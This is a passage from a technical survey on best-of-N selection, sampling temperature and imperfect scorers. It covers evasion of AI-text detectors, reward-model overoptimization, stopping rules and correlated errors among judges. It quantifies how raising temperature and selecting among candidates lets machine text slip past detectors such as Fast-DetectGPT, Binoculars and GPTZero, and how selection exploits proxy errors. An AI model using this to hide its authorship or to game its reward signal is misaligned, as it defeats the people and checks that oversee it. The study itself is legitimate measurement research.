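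Spreading samples over several temperatures might help if different prompts work best at different temperatures. Wu and colleagues gave four Qwen3 models 1,024 attempts at each of 12 temperatures, plus one attempt at temperature zero. Across five benchmarks, the models solved 7.3 percentage points more of the problems than with 1,024 attempts at 0.6 alone. Much of that gain could come from having 12 times as many attempts, so on one benchmark they also ran 13,312 attempts at a single temperature. This solved no more problems than 1,024 attempts had. Spreading the attempts gained 6.7 points on that benchmark, but this is only two of its 30 problems.

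Orly and colleagues found a smaller benefit from mixing temperatures on a larger dataset. The best possible mixture beat any fixed temperature by about 10% at some sample sizes, but most of that advantage disappeared when they tuned a single temperature to each sample size. Part of the reason is that splitting the samples leaves fewer draws at each prompt's best temperature. If two prompts each pass 10% of the time at their own best temperature and almost never at the other's, splitting 16 draws evenly gives each prompt a 57% chance of at least one pass. A single compromise temperature with a 6% pass rate on both prompts gives 63%, while one with a 4% pass rate gives 48%. When pass rates are small, splitting wins only if the pass rate at the specialised temperature is more than twice the rate at the compromise.

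In these mathematics and programming tests, a pass usually means a correct answer. But a detector can be wrong, so the temperature with the highest pass rate may be the one where the detector makes the most mistakes.

### Temperature and the detector's score

The second effect of temperature is that raising it can help text evade a detector even without selection (N = 1). In the earlier example of a three-token vocabulary with logits 2, 1 and 0, a crude detector could measure how surprising a text is by averaging −ln of each token's probability at temperature 1. Text written at T = 0.5 averages 0.56 nats per token, text at T = 1 averages 0.83 and text at T = 2 averages 1.09. If the detector flags everything below 1 nat as machine-written, it will catch nearly all long texts at the two lower temperatures and miss nearly all at the highest.

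Sampling settings affect how easily generated text is detected. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito et al., 2019) compared three ways of sampling from GPT-2, though not different temperatures. When GPT-2 sampled from only the 40 most likely tokens (top-k sampling), a BERT classifier was right 88% of the time and trained human raters 64%. When it sampled from all tokens, the classifier's accuracy fell to 79% and the raters' rose to 71%. Cutting out unlikely words removes the odd choices that people notice, but it leaves common words over-represented, which a classifier can detect. Classifiers also transferred badly between settings. One trained on top-k text was right only 44% of the time on text sampled from all tokens.

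Raising the temperature can let much more machine text past a detector. In *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024) had the open model Zephyr write short news-like posts, and set each detector to flag about 5% of human posts. Raising the temperature to 1.2 cut the share of machine posts caught by the open-source detector Fast-DetectGPT from 86% to 54%, and by GPTZero from 88% to 54%. For a classifier they trained on text from three other models, the share fell only from 95% to 88%, but that classifier wrongly flagged 40% of human articles when they came from the BBC instead of CNN.

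Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) made the widest comparison, in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. They took 2,000 human texts and their prompts from 11 domains, and had Llama-3.2-3B answer each prompt under 37 sampling settings. Selected results show how detection and text quality changed together. The human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3.

| Setting | Perplexity of the text | AUROC, Binoculars | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT |
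|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 107.6 | 0.071 | 0.444 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.167 |

Temperature 1.3 caused the largest drop, lowering Binoculars' AUROC to 0.0019. The paper's conclusion instead singles out the repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once the text has used them, but the lowest AUROCs with that setting were around 0.016.

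Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.002, where guessing would give 0.5. It separated the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong order, scoring nearly every machine text as more human than the human ones. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold, for suspiciously high scores, would fix this. Fast-DetectGPT had the more serious problem with the repetition penalty because its scores for human and machine texts overlapped almost completely.

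Dubois and colleagues describe the texts behind the lowest figures, generated at temperatures from 1.1 to 1.3, as nonsensical, so any reader would notice something wrong. The moderate results are more worrying. Under one setting that removes only very unlikely tokens, the variety of words was close to that of human writing and the perplexity was 17.4, yet the AUROC was only 0.77 for Binoculars and 0.78 for Fast-DetectGPT.

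Binoculars compares a text's perplexity under one language model with the divergence between that model's next-token predictions and a second model's. This divergence predicted these failures better than perplexity did. The correlation with Binoculars' AUROC was −0.85 for divergence and −0.46 for perplexity. The two models' predictions diverge more on strange text, and Binoculars treats this as a sign of a human author.

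Training on varied settings made classifiers much more accurate. A RoBERTa classifier trained only on temperatures below 1 was right 63% of the time on text from temperatures above 1, while one trained on a mixture of all settings was right at least 95% of the time on each setting. But when Dubois and colleagues replaced the human test articles with news from another source, average accuracy fell to 72%, much as the 2024 classifier had failed on the BBC.

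### Separating temperature from selection

An experiment that raises N and the temperature together cannot tell which of them changed the score. Let P<sub>N</sub>(T) be the share of best-of-N outputs that pass at temperature T. For a move from one draw at temperature T to N draws at temperature T′, the change splits into

$$P_N(T')-P_1(T)=\underbrace{P_1(T')-P_1(T)}_{\text{temperature}}+\underbrace{P_N(T')-P_1(T')}_{\text{selection}}$$

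In the 2024 figures, Fast-DetectGPT passed 14% of Zephyr's posts at the normal temperature and 46% at temperature 1.2. If every prompt had the same pass rate, best-of-4 at temperature 1.2 would pass 91% of the time. Temperature alone accounts for 32 points of that 77-point increase, so comparing only the first and last figures would overstate the effect of selection.

**Every temperature therefore needs its own N = 1 baseline.** The N-fold cap on the effect of selection also holds only at a fixed temperature, because temperature changes the reference model's distribution.

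The baseline costs no extra generation, because the candidates already drawn for best-of-N are themselves single draws. The same pool also gives results for every smaller N. If c of M candidates pass, the standard estimate of the chance that at least one of K would pass, which Wu and colleagues use for correct answers, is

$$1-\binom{M-c}{K}\Big/\binom{M}{K}$$

With 5 passes among 100 candidates, this gives 5% for K = 1 and 59% for K = 16.

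When measuring the baseline, adding prompts usually helps more than adding candidates per prompt. By Bay and Yearick's formula with ρ = 0.1, 16 candidates for each of 100 prompts are as informative about the average pass rate as 640 independent texts. One candidate for each of 1,600 prompts requires generating the same number of texts but is as informative as 1,600 independent ones.

Researchers should also measure text quality at every temperature, both for single draws and for the selected candidates, since a detector that favours surprising text may pick the most garbled candidate. Low perplexity alone is a poor measure of quality. In the 2025 study, text at temperature 0.5 had a perplexity of 2.6, far below the human 14.3, because it was repetitive. Human ratings, or a comparison with human texts on the same prompts, can show whether a higher pass rate came with readable writing.

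## Where the gains level off or reverse

As N grows, best-of-N results usually level off and sometimes decline. Four causes can produce this pattern, and the right response depends on the cause, because extra samples help with some and do harm with others.

| Cause | Selecting detector's score | True value | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied scores | Stops rising | Stops changing | How many candidates share the top score |
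| Few distinct outputs | Stops rising, sometimes with a later jump | Stops changing, sometimes with a later jump | How many different texts the candidates contain |
| Prompts of unequal difficulty | Average stalls, then rises again | Average may do the same | A separate curve for each group of prompts |
| Errors among the highest scores | Keeps rising | Levels off or falls | Independent labels for the winners at several values of N |

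As before, a text's true value is how free it actually is of the target property. The selected text's average score on the detector used for selection cannot fall as N grows, so detecting a decline in true value requires a held-out measure.

### Tied scores

If a classifier gives all N candidates the same score, best-of-N picks one at random, which is the same as drawing a single text. The KL divergence is then zero at every N, although the usual bound for N = 16 is 1.84 nats.

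AI-text detectors can score texts so uniformly that best-of-N has little basis for choosing among them. For *SlopBench*, a benchmark of repetitive AI prose, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) sent 18 texts from six models to the commercial detector Pangram, which rated all of them 100% AI. That score could not have ranked the texts, but the sample is small, as Roongta and colleagues acknowledge. Even if 15% of such texts passed, all 18 would fail about once in 20 tries, and best-of-16 would find a passing text 93% of the time. Rounding can also hide differences between texts. Machine probabilities of 99.6% and 99.99% both display as 100%, but a program with access to the unrounded numbers could still rank them.

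Ties may also occur only at the top of the scale. Suppose 5% of a model's texts get the maximum score. With 59 candidates, best-of-N returns one of these texts 95% of the time, and adding more has almost no effect. The KL divergence levels off at ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and the true value levels off at the average for that 5%. The ties also limit the damage, because selection cannot favour the classifier's worst mistakes within the tied group.

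In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured how much coarse scores reduce the gain from best-of-N selection, using 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. GPT-5 rated each answer from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Choosing by these ratings achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, a random pick among them averages 0.74, which is 0.16 below the best answer.

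A routine accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. The ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from some prompts having better answers than others, which does not help in choosing between answers to one prompt. In the normal model, selection achieves a share of the possible gain equal to the within-prompt correlation. That share would be 27% here, close to the actual 21%.

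The judge could often separate answers it had rated equally when it compared them directly. When Landesberg had it pick the better answer in each of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The set included 500 easy pairs, which raised both shares. In a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than rating answers separately, so the extra calls are not always worthwhile. Recalibrating the ratings without changing their order had almost no effect, as expected, since the method uses only the order.

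### Running out of distinct outputs

If a model has ten equally likely outputs, the KL divergence levels off at ln 10, or 2.3 nats, once best-of-N nearly always selects the best output. Beirami and colleagues calculated the exact divergence for models with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely outputs. In each case it levelled off when N was close to the number of outputs.

If the outputs are not equally likely, a flat stretch may be temporary. In one of their examples, the best of five outputs has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence soon flattens near 1.4 nats, where best-of-N nearly always returns the best of the four common outputs. It rises again as N approaches 10,000 and the rare output begins to appear, then levels off at 9.2 nats. In another example, the three best outputs have probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001, and the divergence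 rises in steps, climbing again when N is about 1,000 and about 100,000.

A plateau between N = 100 and N = 500 is weak evidence about N = 5,000, because more draws could turn up a rare output that scores higher. That output could be an excellent text or a false pass. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise notes that whether best-of-N finds a rare exploit in practice depends on the exploit's probability under the reference model and on the number of draws.

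When outputs are short, counting the distinct texts among the candidates shows whether they lack variety. With ten equally likely outputs, 16 draws contain about eight distinct texts on average, and 64 draws almost always contain all ten. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, but they may still be alike in what the detector measures. If a detector responds mainly to sentence length and the model always writes sentences of similar length, a thousand different texts will have nearly the same score. A more precise score would separate them only by trivial differences. It is better to make the candidates more varied, for example by raising the temperature, and to measure a separate N = 1 baseline for the new setting.

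### Prompts of unequal difficulty

An average over prompts can stall even when nothing is wrong with the detector or the model. Suppose that a single draw passes with probability 0.2 on half of the prompts and 0.001 on the other half. The last column shows what would happen if every prompt had the average pass rate of about 10%:

| N | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Average | Equal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
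| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 59% | 0.4% | 30% | 35% |
| 16 | 97% | 1.6% | 49% | 82% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 6.2% | 53% | 99.9% |
| 256 | practically 100% | 23% | 61% | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 63% | 82% | practically 100% |
| 3,000 | practically 100% | 95% | 98% | practically 100% |

Going from 16 candidates to 64 adds less than four points to the pass rate because the easy prompts have reached their limit and the hard ones have barely started to improve. The small gain doesn't mean that half of all texts can never pass. Separate curves for easy and hard prompts would make this clear.

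The groups can be hard to identify from a small pool. With 100 candidates for each hard prompt, about 90% of those prompts would have no pass at all and would look the same as prompts on which nothing can pass. Resampling until a text passes uses samples more efficiently than a fixed N, since an easy prompt takes five draws on average and a hard one takes 1,000. However, a pass on a hard prompt is more likely to be false, so the average pass rate can keep rising after the true value has stopped rising.

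### The curve measured in 2022

Ties, repeated outputs and mixed prompts can each stop the gains even when the score and the true value agree. The fourth cause is a disagreement between the two, in which the true value falls while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough labels from people would have cost too much. This "gold" model labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy then chose the best of N answers, and the gold model scored that answer.

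Let R be the winner's gain in gold reward over a single draw, and let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The results fitted

$$R=d(a-bd)$$

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the proxy. The term ad is the gain from selection, and bd² is a loss that grows faster. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

$$\frac{dR}{dd}=a-2bd=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad R^*=\frac{a^2}{4b}$$

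The whole gain is gone at d = a/b, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving ln N − (N−1)/N = 4 gives N ≈ 147.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
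| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad. Best-of-16 achieves 90% of the maximum gain with about a ninth of the samples, and the gain does not fall to zero until N reaches about 24 million. The best N is much less certain than the maximum gain, because N grows exponentially with the KL divergence. A 20% larger b would lower the best N to about 43, and a 20% smaller b would raise it to about 1,400.

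Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000. Its constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and the gold reward peaked higher with larger proxies. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In a smaller test, a larger answer-writing model gained less from selection, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger model did not allow harder selection with the same proxy.

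Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline, because they only make the true value rise more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer.

The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any disagreement between the model and people. The formula cannot hold at every N, because it predicts an unlimited loss as d grows, whereas a property such as the share of toxic outputs has a worst possible value. If the target property is machine authorship, there is no peak, although the quality of the writing may still have one.

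### How many times the curve can turn

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out to prove that best-of-N curves have at most one turning point. If so, as N increases, the true value can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A single peak would be easy to find by increasing N until the true value begins to fall.

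Their theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that a text's true value is 0 in the bottom half of the score ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th percentile, and 1 in the top 0.01%. The average true value of the winner then rises from 0.49 at N = 1 to 0.93 at N = 6, falls to 0.05 at N = 460, and rises again to 0.99 at N = 50,000, so the curve turns twice.

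Gui and colleagues prove the correct condition. Let Q(u) be the average true value of texts whose score has rank u, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest. The winner's average true value is

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

and one more candidate changes it by

$$V(N+1)-V(N)=\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

The weight u<sup>N</sup>(1−u) is largest at u = N/(N+1), so with 99 candidates, the effect of adding another depends mostly on whether the true value is rising or falling around the 99th percentile of scores. Averaging can smooth out turns in Q but not create them, so **the best-of-N curve never has more turning points than Q, the curve of true value against score rank**. If the true value rises with rank up to some point and then falls, the best-of-N curve has at most one peak. In the counterexample, Q itself turns twice.

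The condition applies to an average over prompts only if Q is averaged in the same way. If one group of prompts peaks at N = 4 and another at N = 1,000, the combined curve can have two peaks.

Reversals were uncommon in the experiments by Gui and colleagues. Four reward models each ranked 256 answers to every problem in two sets of mathematics problems. When the models were given both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline at any N up to 256. When one model, Tulu, was given only the answers, its accuracy on one problem set peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by N = 256. The answers in the top 1% of its scores were correct 3 percentage points less often than the average answer to the same problem. In public collections of answers to several kinds of task, failures of this sort were rare and all involved writing code.

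### Finding where to stop

The method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, HedgeTune, needs a sample of candidates that have both a detector score and a trusted label. It converts the scores to ranks, estimates Q from the labels and finds the N at which the slope of the curve is zero:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

Suppose that Q(u) = u − 0.5u<sup>99</sup>. The true value then rises with the score up to about the 96th percentile and falls steeply after it. Integrating gives

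$$V(N)=\frac{N}{N+1}-\frac{0.5N}{N+99}$$

This value rises from 0.50 at N = 1 to a peak of 0.87 at N = 15, then falls to 0.64 at N = 256. Stopping at N = 15 takes less compute than continuing to 256 and gives a better result.

For a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each from a small language model, Pythia 1.4B. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward, and much smaller proxies selected among the answers. Where the true reward rose and then fell, the researchers could identify the best N. With some proxies, selection lowered the true reward from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all.

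The labels must include enough top-scoring texts. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, the errors had a tail only slightly heavier than a normal distribution's. In theory, all the gains from selection would eventually disappear, but the curve was still rising at N = 512. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, propose a rule that needs no labels. They consider problems with right and wrong answers, where each group's scores follow a normal distribution. Right answers have the higher mean, by an amount Δμ, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, by an amount Δσ, so more candidates help at first and later do harm. Setting the approximate best scores of the two groups equal gives the N at which wrong answers catch up:

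$$N^*\approx e^{\frac{1}{2}\left(\Delta\mu/\Delta\sigma\right)^2}$$

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this gives an N of about 7. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, N is about 3,000, so a small error in the estimated standard deviations can change N several hundredfold.

The formula also doesn't account for how common wrong answers are. In the safety-filter simulation by Wachi and colleagues, where safe passes outnumbered false ones 39 to 1, the formula would give an N of 1.3, but the average best score among false passes catches up with that of safe passes at about N = 500. Yano and colleagues describe their formula only as a rough guide to the scale of the optimum.

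A stopping point can be calculated without labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores and assuming that the one with the higher mean contains the right answers. A detector with systematic errors could violate this assumption, and the violation would not be visible from the scores alone. If every candidate is machine-written, there is no group of human texts, but the program can still fit two curves and calculate a stopping point.

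### How training data limits the gain

A better classifier raises the peak, but the improvement from additional training data is slow. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train their proxies and found no tidy formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true values of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that selection may use, the average gain in true value is at most

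$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The part with K is the same limit that Mroueh derived for the score. The part with M comes from counting the answers in the data. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and it contains no information about any other answers. The best possible use of the data is to pick the best of those 2pM answers. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the bound stops rising because the data contains no more information to guide selection.

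Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any tested N. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a linear fit in M.

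The evidence for slow growth is strong, but it is weaker for growth with the square root of ln M specifically. A linear fit in ln M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted slightly better than its square root, explaining 95.4% of the variation against 95.1%. Statistical tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

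A developer cannot use the formula to choose N, because p is unknown for a real classifier. The theory also treats every answer as separate, whereas real classifiers learn patterns that apply to texts they have never seen. The reward models in the experiments learned from comparisons, while most toxicity filters and AI-text detectors learn from individually labelled texts. If the same relationship held for them, going from 600 training examples to 300,000 would raise √(ln M) by only 40%. Doubling √(ln M) from its value at 1,000 examples would take a trillion examples.

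## What it means for a gain to carry over to a held-out detector

Classifiers improve slowly with more training data, so in practice best-of-N selects with a detector that still makes mistakes. Researchers usually check a gain by scoring the selected texts with a held-out detector. If that score also rises, the texts may have improved, or the two detectors may make the same mistakes.

### The transfer formula

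Let S be the selecting detector's score and H the held-out detector's score. Measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate for the same prompt, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ<sub>SH</sub>. Then

$$E[H_{\text{winner}}]=\rho_{SH}\,E[\max S]$$

**The held-out gain is the gain on the selecting detector times the correlation between the two detectors.** This is because the held-out score H equals ρ<sub>SH</sub>·S, where S is the selecting detector's score, plus a remainder that is independent of S. The program chooses by S alone, so the remainder averages zero for the chosen candidate, as it does for any other.

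*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves the formula for best-of-N. The general result is much older, and *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (Pham, 2020) credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos.

With a correlation of 0.6 and N = 16, a gain of 1.77 standard deviations on the selecting detector becomes an average gain of 1.06 on the held-out one. By Pham's variance formula, the winning candidates' held-out scores have a standard deviation of about 0.86, so roughly one winner in nine scores below the average candidate on the held-out detector.

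Raising the held-out score by the full 1.77 would take about 370 candidates. A common approximation for large N, N<sup>1/ρ²</sup>, gives 2,200. Reddy M and Karmakar found that this approximation overestimated the number of candidates needed by up to 24 times at practical sizes, and they recommend solving the exact formula instead.

### Why the correlation has to come from one prompt

Agreement about which prompts get better answers raises the correlation over a whole dataset, but not the gain from selection.

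In Landesberg's main experiment, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the reference labels was 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the ratings and 81% of the variance in the labels, so agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 prompts. The last column shows how much of the improvement available from perfect selection each judge achieved:

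| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

When the reference label is used as the held-out score, the transfer formula predicts that the last two columns will match. They differ by at most six percentage points for every judge.

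The candidates also have to resemble the ones that best-of-N will choose among. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main dataset, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at ranking the similar answers. In a pilot with four answers per prompt from a single model, the overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29. Choosing answers with the judge gave only 2% of the possible gain, but the pilot had just 24 prompts.

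### When scores are not normal

Reddy M and Karmakar also tested the formula outside the normal model, where its predictions were too high in one test and too low in the other. In the first, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether short programs were correct, then ran the programs to check. The classifier's correlation with the results was about 0.50, but at N = 4,096 its winners scored only 32% as high as a perfect selector's. In the second, language models judged Python code without running it. The correlation was only about 0.12, yet the best-of-32 winners scored 74% as high as a perfect selector's.

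The second mismatch arises partly because the measure compares total scores instead of gains, so it credits a judge for candidates that were already good before selection.

Rank correlation is a better predictor, because best-of-N uses only the order of the selecting scores. Reddy M and Karmakar combined it with the actual distribution of test results and, on 21 coding problems, predicted the outcomes for the language-model judge with a median error of 4 percentage points. For the simple classifier, the error was still 14 points. The classifier's mistakes depended on particular features of the programs, and a single correlation over all candidates does not describe the few with the highest scores.

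### True value, shared error and private error

The correlation shows how far a gain should carry over, but not whether the texts improved. For that, the error in the one-detector model has to be split in two:

$$S=V+C+A\qquad H=V+C+B$$

V is the text's true value, C is the error that both detectors share, and A and B are the errors specific to each detector. Suppose that all four are independent and normal, with variances of 0.4 for V, 0.2 for C and 0.4 each for A and B. Each detector's score then has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

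Selection raises each part of S in proportion to its variance. At N = 16, the gain of 1.77 consists of 0.71 true value (V), 0.35 shared error (C) and 0.71 private error. The held-out detector shares V and C with the selecting detector, so its gain is 0.71 + 0.35 = 1.06, a third of which is error.

Other splits would give exactly the same two scores:

| Variance of true value | Variance of shared error | Selecting gain | Held-out gain | True gain |
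|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0 |

Agreement between two detectors therefore does not prove improvement. In this model, the held-out gain is only an upper limit on the true gain. The last row describes machine authorship, where V does not vary, so any gain that carries over to another AI-text detector comes only from errors the two detectors share.

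A weak held-out result is also ambiguous, because private error in the held-out detector may make a gain look smaller without changing how much the texts improved. If B had a variance of 3.4 instead of 0.4, the winner's held-out score would still rise by 1.06 points on average, but the standard deviation of H would double, so the rise would be only 0.53 standard deviations.

### Reward models that agreed until selection

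How much error two models share depends on what their training had in common. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with reward models built on T5, a Google language model. At each of three sizes, they pretrained T5 five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the sample of text it learns from. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, writing helpful replies and keeping news summaries factual.

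On ordinary validation data, the models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, with 3 billion parameters, they chose the better Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across the 25 models. The standard deviations for the other two tasks were 0.6 and 0.5 points.

Selection brought out their differences. Eisenstein and colleagues had each model choose the best of N outputs, then scored the winners with the others. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, the reported scores give these gains over a single draw:

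| N | Selecting model | Other models, same pretraining | Other models, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 (90%) | 0.49 (76%) |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.58 (89%) | 1.35 (76%) |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 (89%) | 1.68 (76%) |

As the transfer formula predicts, the share that carried over hardly changed with N. Assuming the models' scores vary equally, about 76% of the variance among candidates was common to all the models, which includes both true value and any errors shared by every model. Another 13% was error common to models with the same pretraining, and the remaining 11% was specific to one model.

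For helpful replies, 81% of the gain at N = 32 carried over to models with different pretraining and 89% to models with the same pretraining. Larger models did not close the gap on either task.

Much of a gain can carry over even when the models rank different texts highest. Given 64 Reddit summaries, two of the largest models ranked the same one highest only 26% of the time if their pretraining differed, and 43% if it was the same.

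In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, then used one to train a chatbot and the other to measure its progress. Both reward models started from base models with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this limited the models' diversity and may have led the test to overstate how well gains carry over.

### What ensembles can remove

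If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues compared single models with ensembles of five, using a larger T5 reward model as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the selected output to a single draw, for the largest models:

| Selector | Reddit summaries, N = 64 | Helpful replies, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
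| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average of five, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Average of five, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, as the judge. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single models. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining were clearly better for the summaries, but for helpful replies the difference was not statistically significant.

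In the variance model, averaging detectors has a limited benefit because it cancels most of their private error but none of the error they share. Suppose five detectors have the variances of the worked example and all make the same shared error. Selecting by their average at N = 16 raises the true value by 0.86, compared with 0.71 for one detector, but the shared error in the winner also rises, from 0.35 to 0.43. Even with an unlimited number of such detectors, the true gain would stop at 0.91, with 0.46 of shared error.

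Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors when they used the ensembles for reinforcement learning, which changed the model much more than best-of-N did. In the helpfulness preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained lists. After training with the ensemble, or with any of three of its five members, roughly 50% of the model's replies did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original posts, while news summaries trained for factuality became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

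All the ensemble members rewarded these habits, so their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully on texts close to their training data but can all err in the same direction on texts far from it. The PaLM 2 judge's ratings showed declines in quality during reinforcement learning that the T5 judge's ratings did not, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preferences as the ensemble can make a gain look more durable than it is.

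*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was more optimistic about ensembles. Its reward models all started from the same kind of pretrained model and differed only in the starting values of their final layer and the order of the training data. But a larger reward model supplied the training labels and scored the results, so the experiment did not account for any of that model's errors about human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and attribute their more cautious conclusions partly to that difference.

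### Shared errors among newer judges

Language models now do much of the judging, and they share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

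The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. By the survey formula for correlated draws, nine judges with this correlation provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost because its errors were correlated.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on one benchmark, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Across all six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the average correlation.

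Two other results fit the earlier finding that training history matters. Two judges that Hossain and colleagues trained from the same Qwen model with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different open models. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

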